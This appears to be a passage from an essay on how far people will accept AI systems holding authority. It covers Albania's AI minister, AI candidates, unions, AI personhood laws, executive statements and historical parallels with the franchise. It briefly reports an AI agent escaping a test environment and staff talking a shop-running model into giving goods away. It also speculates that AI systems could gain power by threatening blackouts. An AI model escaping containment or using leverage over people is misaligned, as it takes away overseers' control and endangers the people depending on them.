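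Few people seem to have minded Diella as a chatbot. It had been helping citizens on the Albanian government's website since January 2025, and DESIblitz reports that it issued more than 36,000 official documents in nearly a million interactions. The opposition Democratic Party objected to making it a minister. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, the party argued that a machine cannot take responsibility for its choices and so should not carry out public duties. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, likewise told the broadcaster DW that a minister has to be a physical person who is accountable to citizens.

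Rama's answer to this was a decree, quoted in Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, under which the prime minister himself "assumes responsibility" for setting up and running the virtual ministry. Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down this arrangement, and on 8 October 2026 the court refused by a majority vote. According to the court's statement, published in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the judges had no power to review the decrees because the disputed wording affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, and because the 39 members were not a party to any dispute between branches of government. The court can also review whether a minister is eligible for office, but it found that Diella did not hold a constitutional office, whatever the decrees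 called it.

The government won the case because its AI minister isn't legally a minister. The court added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) also reports. The court published its full decision a month later, and the headline of Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) says that no new ministry exists. Of the four degrees, Diella's title suggests delegated power, but the court recognised Diella only as a tool.

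According to DESIblitz, Diella is only meant to help officials with four stages of a tender, such as setting price ceilings, and a human expert signs off each one. IntelliNews reported that, as of August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. By then, prosecutors were investigating whether senior officials at the agency that built Diella had rigged contracts, though not the contract to develop Diella itself. They had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted them. A year earlier, Kayser-Bril had warned that a system nobody could audit might make tenders easier to rig, because whoever controlled the software could favour a bidder without leaving a trace. Albanians who distrust Diella may therefore distrust its owners rather than the AI itself.

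The actor Anila Bisha has also gone to court over the use of her face and voice for Diella. According to the Tirana Times, she says her contract covered only the website's assistant, and she wants the court to suspend the "minister". The government denies misusing her likeness. Albanians haven't yet been able to respond to the appointment in a general election, because Rama's party won the latest one four months before he appointed Diella.

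Voters elsewhere have had the chance to vote for AI candidates, but few have done so. The table uses figures from Kayser-Bril and from Latin America Reports' *‘Gaitana IA’* (2026).

| Candidate | Contest | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Gray, a lawyer who promised to be guided by opinion-gathering software | Seat in the British parliament, 2023 | 99 | 0.3% |
| Victor Miller, who promised to let his chatbot VIC govern | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | 327 | About 3% |
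| Gaitana IA, a platform for making decisions by consensus | Indigenous seats in Colombia's Congress, 2026 | Under 3,000 | Under 2% |

In each case a human would have held the office. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that Miller offered to be VIC's "meat avatar" and that OpenAI, whose model VIC used, rushed to shut it down. If VIC had won, a company that no resident of Cheyenne had elected could therefore have disabled the city's government. Gaitana was closer to a new kind of party than to an AI politician. Its co-founder, Natalia Aase, told Latin America Reports that humans were leading the project and that the software only organised what its users proposed.

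These results are weak evidence that voters reject AI rule, because unknown candidates without a big party usually get few votes anyway. Still, voters seem much more willing to consult an AI system than to elect one. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Americans who used AI to research their ballots before the November elections, and in some cases to choose a candidate. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions were asking chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots got some voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Among people who use AI companions, 11% had asked one for help deciding who or what to vote for, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

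Voters can defeat an AI candidate in an ordinary election. But if AI systems gain political influence mainly as advisers, elections will give people few chances to refuse that influence, because a town can't vote on whether its residents ask their phones for advice.

### Songs, chess and Go

Listeners have accepted some synthetic performers, at least when they like the song. In 2025 Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, used the music generator Suno to turn her lyrics into songs by an imaginary singer, Xania Monet. Radio stations played one of them often enough for it to enter a Billboard airplay chart, and Jones got a record deal. That November "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. That is weak evidence of the song's popularity, because few people still buy downloads and a few thousand sales can be enough for first place.

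Other musicians objected much more than listeners did, possibly because they were the ones losing rank. Some chart organizers took the musicians' side. In January 2026, Sweden's music industry body kept a song by an artist called Jacub off the official chart because it was mainly AI-generated, although it had been the most-streamed song on Spotify in Sweden. The decision only stopped the song from being ranked alongside human work, and Swedes could still listen to it.

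The public may agree with that rule. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer and Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries and found that 97% couldn't reliably tell AI-generated music from human music. But 80% wanted AI-generated music to be labeled, and about half wanted to keep fully AI-generated songs out of the main charts. Many people apparently care whether a song was made by AI even when they can't tell by listening.

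Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines for longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. South Korea's Go association then gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank. The honour was easy to give because AlphaGo wasn't going to take anyone's place in the next tournament.

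Both games kept separate human competitions. Chess programs play one another in their own contests. Humans train with them, but organisers punish players who consult them during a game. Interest in human chess has grown, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. This is the best real-world evidence that people can keep their standing with one another after machines surpass them.

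Separating human competition from machines didn't protect everyone. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there would be an entity he couldn't defeat. The separation works unusually well in chess because spectators pay to watch two people struggle, which a stronger machine can't offer. A café owner who wants background music may not care whether anyone struggled to make it, so musicians can still lose that customer even if they keep machines out of the charts.

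### Jobs and money

Unions have had some success in limiting AI, mostly by negotiating terms for its use rather than banning it. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that followed, studios can't require writers to use AI or treat AI-generated text as source material to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get actors' consent and pay them when making digital copies of them. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a person must notify the union and bargain over it.

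Other unions have dealt with automation more broadly. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a contract that rules out fully automated equipment until 2030. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Workers Union instead negotiated severance of $2,000 for each year of service for members who lose their jobs to new technology. Someone who has worked in a hotel kitchen for ten years would get only $20,000.

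These contracts are good evidence that people can negotiate the terms on which they accept AI tools. The employer is responsible for the system, and the union can file a grievance if the employer breaks the terms. But only about a tenth of American workers belong to a union. The contracts also expire, and the union then has to win the same terms again. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios couldn't make shows without them. If AI systems learn to write good scripts, the next strike will threaten studios less, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts.

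AI systems that handle money have met less resistance, perhaps because they have taken so little from anyone. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. Strangers then sent the chatbot a cryptocurrency it had promoted, and for a while its holdings were worth millions of dollars. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money and approved its posts, so in practice a human held the fortune. He planned for a non-profit organisation to hold it until the law allowed an AI system to own property.

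In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, where it chose the stock and set the prices. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a later version, its reporters persuaded the system to give away nearly everything. The customers were testing the system and having fun, and neither company would have minded much about the losses. But the customers behaved as Karpus's players did, and they probably wouldn't have done the same to a new shopkeeper who had to make up the losses from her wages. People may readily accept AI systems that own money if they expect to get some of that money themselves.

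### Whether daily use is consent

A woman who consults a chatbot every day may have thought about it and decided it's worth having. Or she may have slipped into a habit, or feel that she would fall behind if she stopped. Her behaviour looks the same in each case, but her vote on a proposal to restrict chatbots would depend on her reason for using them.

Pressure from employers can't explain most of the use. Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of adults without jobs had used a language model in the past week, and that 55% of ChatGPT users used it only for personal reasons. They also found that 51% of users had given up on a particular chatbot because it performed badly. This is decent evidence that people have a real choice between chatbots, but weaker evidence that they have a choice about whether to use AI at all, because many of those who gave up on one chatbot presumably moved to another.

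Some people may also use AI out of habit. Besides the 39% who thought they were becoming too dependent, 51% of users said they felt lazy at least some of the time when they used AI. Users who feel this way may welcome a rule that makes them use it less, much as some smokers support smoking bans.

Research on social media offers the best way to detect social pressure. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. They wanted about $59 on average if other students stayed on it, but they would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many used TikTok only because other students did, and would have preferred a world without it.

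A similar experiment could ask students what they would pay for everyone on their course to lose access to chatbots. Their answers would probably depend on what they use chatbots for. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof benefits whether or not other students use one, so her use looks like consent. If she uses it to polish job applications only because every other applicant does, she is in the kind of arms race that Frank describes, and her use is poor evidence of consent.

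The employer may also use AI to read her application. She didn't choose that system and can't switch to another, and if it rejects her, she may never learn that it was involved. Surveys of AI use don't count her as a user, so we couldn't infer her consent from them even if every user had consented.

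## Where political, business and religious leaders stand

Employers, not job applicants, choose the AI systems that screen applications. Companies build those systems, and legislatures decide whether to allow them. Nearly all the leaders who have spoken publicly on the subject say they want humans to stay in charge, but they differ much more in what they have done about it.

### The dispute of November 2026

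On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios published Mills's report that some Anthropic staff expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases favour it. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Supporters take the argument for yielding to AI in hospitals and apply it to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They consider it irrational, perhaps even unethical, to keep control once AI is demonstrably better. They compare this to driving, which they think people should mostly give up once statistics show that autonomous cars are safer.

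Mills gave no figure for how many employees hold this view, and it isn't company policy. Anthropic told her that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control. She also cited an old product slide, made public during a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though it is hard to know how seriously anyone meant it.

Rival executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told The New York Times on 18 November that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" and warned that it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He also called curing cancer in exchange for all human agency "a terrible sales pitch". Four days later Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, posted that nobody should accept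 a "'handover' of society to AI". In the same post, quoted in Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026), Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating such systems as inevitable.

Amodei replied to Axios within hours. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and that he would reject autocracy even if an autocrat made decisions faster. Axios stood by its report, and a spokesperson said it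 had covered Anthropic's response at length.

Amodei mainly argued that Axios had blurred the difference between governing a society and completing a task. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", but he has a "mixed" view of letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software. He accepts that some uses may have to slow down or stop while people adapt to losing jobs, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

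Axios and Amodei could both be right, because Axios reported that some employees favour handing over some decisions, while Amodei denied that he wants AI to govern. Most of his earlier remarks are also consistent with that denial. When he said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases, he could have been thinking of tasks like driving, and he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". This is harder to reconcile with his denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered it as a possibility, and added that the AI systems' judgements could derive from human values.

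The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's post didn't address these earlier remarks. He also didn't say in the post where the limits on automated AI research should be. He wrote that it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. But Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. The distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a single task, but much less clear for a company or town council that has automated most of its tasks one by one.

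Amodei also accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning they repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. Mills's report offers some support for the charge, since some AI leaders told her privately that they were frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because it was feeding a public backlash. If the charge is right, public hostility is already changing what executives say. Critics of the whole industry want more than a change in rhetoric. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines, and that nobody would if given the chance.

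### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the systems do.

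OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

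The proposal's floor measures how capable a system is, which is different from how much power people have given it. A council could give final authority over its buses to a system far above the floor. The proposal would therefore do little about gradual disempowerment by systems of moderate ability. It might still prevent the most extreme case, in which a system is so capable that people couldn't take power back if they wanted to.

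OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. But in September, when an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are better evidence than the companies' statements of what they would give up for human control, though six weeks is not much to give up.

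### State laws against AI personhood

American state legislators have gone furthest in refusing AI a legal status it doesn't yet have. Parham (2026), in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, counts 23 bills since 2022 on the rights AI systems could hold, and AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) finds such bills in 12 states. Four have become law. The table shows the main examples as they stood in late summer 2026.

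| State | Status | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Legal personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Legal personhood for AI and other nonhuman things |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Legal personhood for AI and other nonhuman things |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | Counting AI, software, hardware or any machine as a person |
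| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026 | Legal personhood for AI |
| Missouri | Passed the Senate, but a House committee rejected it in May 2026 | Personhood, marriage, owning property and senior management posts |
| Ohio | Pending | Personhood, marriage, owning property and company office |
| Wisconsin | Not enacted | Marriage and all other legal rights and responsibilities |

The four laws all deny personhood in general terms. The bills that would deny specific rights, such as owning property, holding company office and marrying, have so far failed or stalled. The most detailed is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would void any attempt to marry an AI system or to make one a director or manager. Anything the system earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused,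 or its developer would be if the design was defective.

Together these rules would block Salib and Goldstein's plan, which requires AI systems to own property. They would also bar AI systems from managing companies, which the four existing laws may not do. AI Frontiers notes that those laws don't address whether an AI system could run a company, which is already a legal person.

The laws have little immediate effect because no AI system had legal personhood. Their main purpose is to stop judges from granting it. AI Frontiers warns that such laws can be hard to undo, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes them because none expires automatically or requires a review if the science changes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it intrudes on judges' powers.

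Few legislators vote against bills that deny AI personhood. Oklahoma's passed the House by 94 to 2. Tennessee's passed the Senate by 26 to 6 and the House by 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, announced a bill in Kentucky that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Most of the sponsors are Republicans, but some Democrats also oppose AI personhood.

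These votes are weaker evidence about AI than they look. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and the early bills were mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers. Legislators in several states copied Utah's list of eleven excluded categories. One of these copies, Missouri's *HB 2286*, lists artificial intelligence alongside weather, plants, astronomical objects and atmospheric gases. Other sponsors worry mostly about companies. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop them from escaping blame by shifting "accidents onto the AI". Someone could share that worry without objecting to an AI system holding a contract.

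Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, told Parham that legislators should consider one right at a time, asking whom it would help and whom it might hurt. The answer for a bank account could easily differ from the answer for marriage.

### Delaware's exception

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering the opposite course. Its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, wants to create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would run. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that a state committee proposed a bill in June to test this under relaxed rules. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* explains that an AIC could hold property, take on debts, sue and be sued, with the agent making the decisions. Each AIC would have one human or corporate member. To avoid liability for the company's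 debts, that member would have to keep it adequately funded, log the agent's activity and tell everyone who dealt with the company that it was a supervised experiment.

This would be close to the third degree of acceptance, legal standing, although the company would hold that standing and a human owner could still receive its profits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for it publicly. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run the scheme, wrote the plan with John Nay, the founder and head of Norm Ai, the firm building it.

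An AI system might one day run a company in Delaware, but the state reserves some medical licences and titles for humans. According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, an act that took effect in April 2026 bars any nonhuman entity from being licensed as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, or from using those titles.

### Presidents, governors and Congress

Politicians disagree more about restraining AI companies than about denying AI personhood. President Trump has dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax" and stresses competition with China, according to Sloan's *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026). In December 2025 he signed an order calling for an end to separate state rules on AI, but Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* notes that bills to deny AI personhood have gone ahead anyway. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat,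 and Mike Braun of Indiana, a Republican, are leading a group to write common standards, and the Republican governors of Utah and Texas have restricted data centres.

In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems in an emergency. Giella also describes a bill to ban superintelligence, which Democrat Yassamin Ansari supports. Neither bill had passed by late November. So far, legislators have mostly enacted the restrictions that burden AI companies least.

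### Religious objections

In a January 2026 message about "overly affectionate" chatbots, Pope Leo XIV warned that technology which exploits people's need for relationships could damage "the social, cultural and political fabric of society". In the Digital Minds Newsletter, Will, Lucius and Bradford report his broader concern that AI systems intrude on human relationships by simulating wisdom, responsibility and friendship. This is mostly an identity threat, because it concerns what people are to one another. The Pope's message was about imitation and attachment, so it doesn't show what he would think of an impersonal system, such as one that set bus timetables.

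American politicians have drawn on the Bible more directly. Moore, who may run for president in 2028, told Axios that in Genesis God gave humanity dominion over land, air and sea, and that "dominion was given to humanity, not to robots". Curi (2026) reports in *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money* that he offered this as the reason people hate AI. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, relies on the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. Joe Nicola, who sponsored Missouri's bill and is the founding pastor of a church, told Parham that "our rights come from God".

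Like the argument from self-rule, this objection doesn't weaken as AI improves. Claggett has remarked that a donkey's ability to speak wouldn't make it human. The objection may therefore be one of the more lasting reasons for refusal, and it appeals to a Democratic governor as well as to conservative pastors. But it mainly rules out the third and fourth degrees of acceptance, because someone who believes that God gave people dominion over the earth can still let machines do work such as ploughing.

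Secular thinkers have also opposed legal personhood for AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called at Davos for a worldwide ban on it, and Bengio warned that legal rights might prevent people from switching off dangerous systems. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has both religious and secular backers.

### What AI researchers think

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compares how 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults answered questions in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive or feel things from its own point of view.

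| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 46% |
| It should have rights to things like energy, maintenance and self-development | 49% | 35% |

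Researchers are much less willing than the public to restrain development. Among researchers, 66% opposed a government ban, compared with 41% of the public. But they are no keener than the public to give AI systems a place in society. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy and to civil and political rights such as voting, and both were divided over protecting the systems' welfare for its own sake. Large majorities in both thought the systems should answer for their actions and treat others well.

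In this survey, 31% of the public supported a government ban, less than half the share in the AIMS survey that year. Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample on Prolific, whose users are friendlier to AI. That can't explain the whole gap, because 57% of the Prolific group in AIMS supported a ban. Dreksler and colleagues also offered a midpoint and an "I don't know" option, while the AIMS percentages exclude people without an opinion.

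The researchers' answers call for even more caution. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, though an interest in AI consciousness can't have drawn them in, because the invitation didn't reveal the exact topic. They had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, and most of them probably have no say over what the largest companies build. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying the people who do that work.

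### Whether elites will split

If the argument from interest is right, elites won't act together, because people who own AI gain from its influence, while officials, professionals and executives lose rank to it. The satisfaction formula from the case for refusal shows how AI could divide people who care equally about rank. Suppose the weight on rank, w, is 3. A manager with 90 out of 100 people below her doubles her income, which adds 0.69 to her satisfaction, but she loses 1.35 when 100 AI systems enter above everyone, so she resents them. An AI company's founder starts with 98 people below him, and his income rises twentyfold. He gains 3.0 and loses 1.47, so he welcomes the AI systems. He may lose no rank if he can take the credit for what his systems do. But if w were 14, the same fall in rank would take away 6.9, more than he gains, and even he should want to keep the AI systems out.

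The heads of AI companies rejected a handover in their statements of November 2026. This seems to contradict the previous point, but owners gain from AI only while it works for them. A system with final authority would outrank Altman and Amodei along with everyone else, so they have reasons of both self-interest and principle to oppose it. Self-interest would lead them to resist the fourth degree of acceptance and promote the second, delegation, and that is roughly what they have done.

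Business lobbying fits the argument better. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the Koch brothers, opposed Nicola's bill because they thought it would stifle innovation, and the House committee then rejected it unanimously. In Delaware, a company that would build the new scheme helped design it. Delaware's law on medical titles and the screenwriters' contract also suggest that professions defend their status where they can, though legislators may have passed the titles law mainly to protect patients.

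The threat AI poses to politicians' own rank doesn't explain their positions well. Trump and Moore both hold high office, so both have rank to lose, yet they disagree about nearly everything else to do with AI. Moore blames money for politicians' failure to protect the public. He told Axios that the people who should be doing so "are also the ones who are profiting", and pointed to members of Congress who trade stocks. But Moore is a probable candidate making an accusation, and belief in the need to compete with China could explain much of the same inaction. Politicians who think voters punish support for AI also have a reason to oppose it, whatever it does to their own rank. Moore credits an "AI earthquake" with helping the Democrats make large gains in November's midterm elections.

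Little is known about where executives of ordinary companies stand. The argument implies that they will resent systems that make better decisions than they do, but Ipsos found that people with higher incomes are less nervous about AI, which suggests otherwise. Many executives may expect AI to replace their subordinates but not them.

There seem to be no systematic surveys of legislators, company directors or clergy on whether AI should own property or hold final authority. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no earlier published comparison between the views of the public and those of AI researchers in general. Public statements are a poor substitute for surveys, particularly statements by people at AI companies. An executive who privately thinks handing authority to AI would be wise has good commercial reasons not to say so, so a useful survey would have to be anonymous.

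## What earlier cases of sharing power suggest

Leaders' statements about AI are a poor guide to what they would do, but many earlier rulers had to decide whether to share power with newcomers. Some shared it under threat, while others thought they were only hiring servants.

### The vote in Europe

In 1830 at most 3% of people in England could vote, and by 1928 almost every adult in Britain could. Those who held power had shared it with people who were likely to tax them. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites did this to prevent revolution.

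In their model, a small rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor are usually too disorganised to revolt, but now and then a war or a slump gives them the chance. A revolution would destroy some of the country's wealth and leave the elite with nothing. To prevent this, the elite can offer the poor money or the vote. Everyone expects the payments to stop when the danger passes. The vote is a lasting commitment, because it lets the poor majority set taxes itself.

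In an example with invented numbers, a poor person earns 10 a year, or 16 when taxes on the rich are as high as they can usefully go. After a revolution the same person would get 13. People value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. During a crisis, a policy of paying the poor only in crisis years is worth as much to them as a steady yearly income of

10 + 6 × (0.1 + 0.9q)

where q is the chance of a crisis in any later year. This year's payment is certain and carries a tenth of the total weight, while all later years together carry the rest.

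| What the poor get | Value if q is 5% | Value if q is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in crisis years only | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| Revolution | 13 | 13 |
| The vote | 16 | 16 |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, if crises are rare, the poor would rather revolt than accept payments, so the elite has to offer the vote. If crises come in most years, payments are enough to prevent a revolt. A working class that is always well organised may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced welfare programmes long before full democracy. Przeworski objects in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) that Germany gave most men the vote at unification and that its early welfare programmes redistributed very little. The exact point at which elites switch from payments to votes is also uncertain. According to *Democratization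 as a Continuous Choice* (2020), Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected that part of their theory.

The original model leaves out repression. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2014) adds it and finds that an elite prefers reform only if repression would cost more than everything the elite expects to lose under democracy. If a rich person would lose 5 a year under democracy, the total loss at the same discount rate is 50, so repression that costs 40 is cheaper. The model therefore predicts that elites will concede when unrest is a serious danger, the poor don't believe promises of later payments, and repression costs more than reform.

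There is fairly good evidence that the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote. Aidt and Jensen found that across Europe from 1820 to 1938, one more revolutionary event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform. In England, farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and found that places near more of them swung further towards candidates who favoured reform. The riots could explain about half of those candidates' gains in the 1831 election. But the reforming government put down the rioters, and its Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to better-off householders instead of to them.

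One well-known quotation is weaker evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that they combined statements from two occasions. He also argues that Grey used "revolution" to mean sweeping electoral change, such as universal suffrage, not an uprising.

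Elites may also have benefited from a wider vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that when few people could vote, politicians won elections by doing favours for individual voters, which left much of the elite worse off. With more voters, politicians had to offer things that everyone could use, such as sewers, clean water and paved roads. British cities badly needed these. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for such improvements. Spending on poor relief fell after 1832, which fits poorly with the theory that the poor win the vote in order to redistribute wealth, though taxes on the rich did rise later.

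Other researchers emphasise party politics. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) finds that peaceful campaigning and political advantage also influenced MPs' votes on reform in 1831. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* argues that the reformers mainly wanted to restrain the executive. Przeworski's worldwide data support the threat theory for the extension of the vote to poorer men, but suggest that parties treated women's suffrage as a way to win elections. *Women & the Vote* (Teele, 2020) likewise finds that where women won the vote gradually, politicians supported women's suffrage if they expected women to vote for them.

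Many rulers shared power by mistake rather than by choice. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every move to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice may help explain up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, rulers trying to prevent democracy made mistakes that weakened their hold on power.

Applied to AI, the threat theory puts people in the place of the elite and AI systems in the place of the poor. It implies that if switching a system off did little harm, people would do that and grant it nothing. Once hospitals, banks and power stations depended on AI, a shutdown might harm people more than sharing power would. But if a system could cause a blackout on any day, like a working class that can revolt in most years, people would have a reason to keep it satisfied every day, whether or not it had legal rights.

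Under the rival theories, AI systems could gain power without threatening anyone. Voters who think politicians favour their friends might bring in AI systems to stop it, and Albania's government said this was the purpose of its AI minister. A party that expected AI systems to vote for it would have a reason to give them the vote, and could then manufacture more supporters. Treisman's finding fits the yielding view, since people could lose power to AI through mistakes they made while trying to keep it.

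The comparison fails because the old elite stood to lose less than people might lose to AI systems. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich can move their wealth into informal production if taxes rise too high, so even a hostile majority leaves them a good deal of it. People need land, food and electricity, and might have no similar way to protect them from AI systems with final authority. British elites could also see how each reform turned out before agreeing to the next. The 1832 Reform Act left about 23 million people without the vote, and the next big extension came 35 years later.

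### Companies as legal persons

Companies have gained more legal rights than any other non-human entity, except perhaps the state. They can own property, make contracts, sue and pay for political advertising, though they can't vote in public elections. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, describes how American companies gained these rights. At the country's founding, a company had only the powers listed in its charter. Judges later extended constitutional rights to companies, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court ruled that they could spend unlimited money on elections.

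No electorate voted on the full set of rights that companies now have. People accepted companies because they were useful. Investors could pool their money without risking their homes, and customers could sue the company itself. Each new right gave judges a precedent for the next.

Company spending on politics has nonetheless stayed unpopular. Montana's voters restricted it in 1912, and their law survived until the Supreme Court struck it down a century later. On 3 November 2026, the state's voters approved Initiative 194, which stops "artificial persons" such as companies, unions and non-profits from spending on elections. It won 65% of the vote, according to *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (Winger, 2026). Companies had spent more than half a billion dollars supporting candidates for Congress by late in the 2026 primaries, according to *Can the States Stop the Corporate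 Domination of Our Politics?* (Baratta, 2026).

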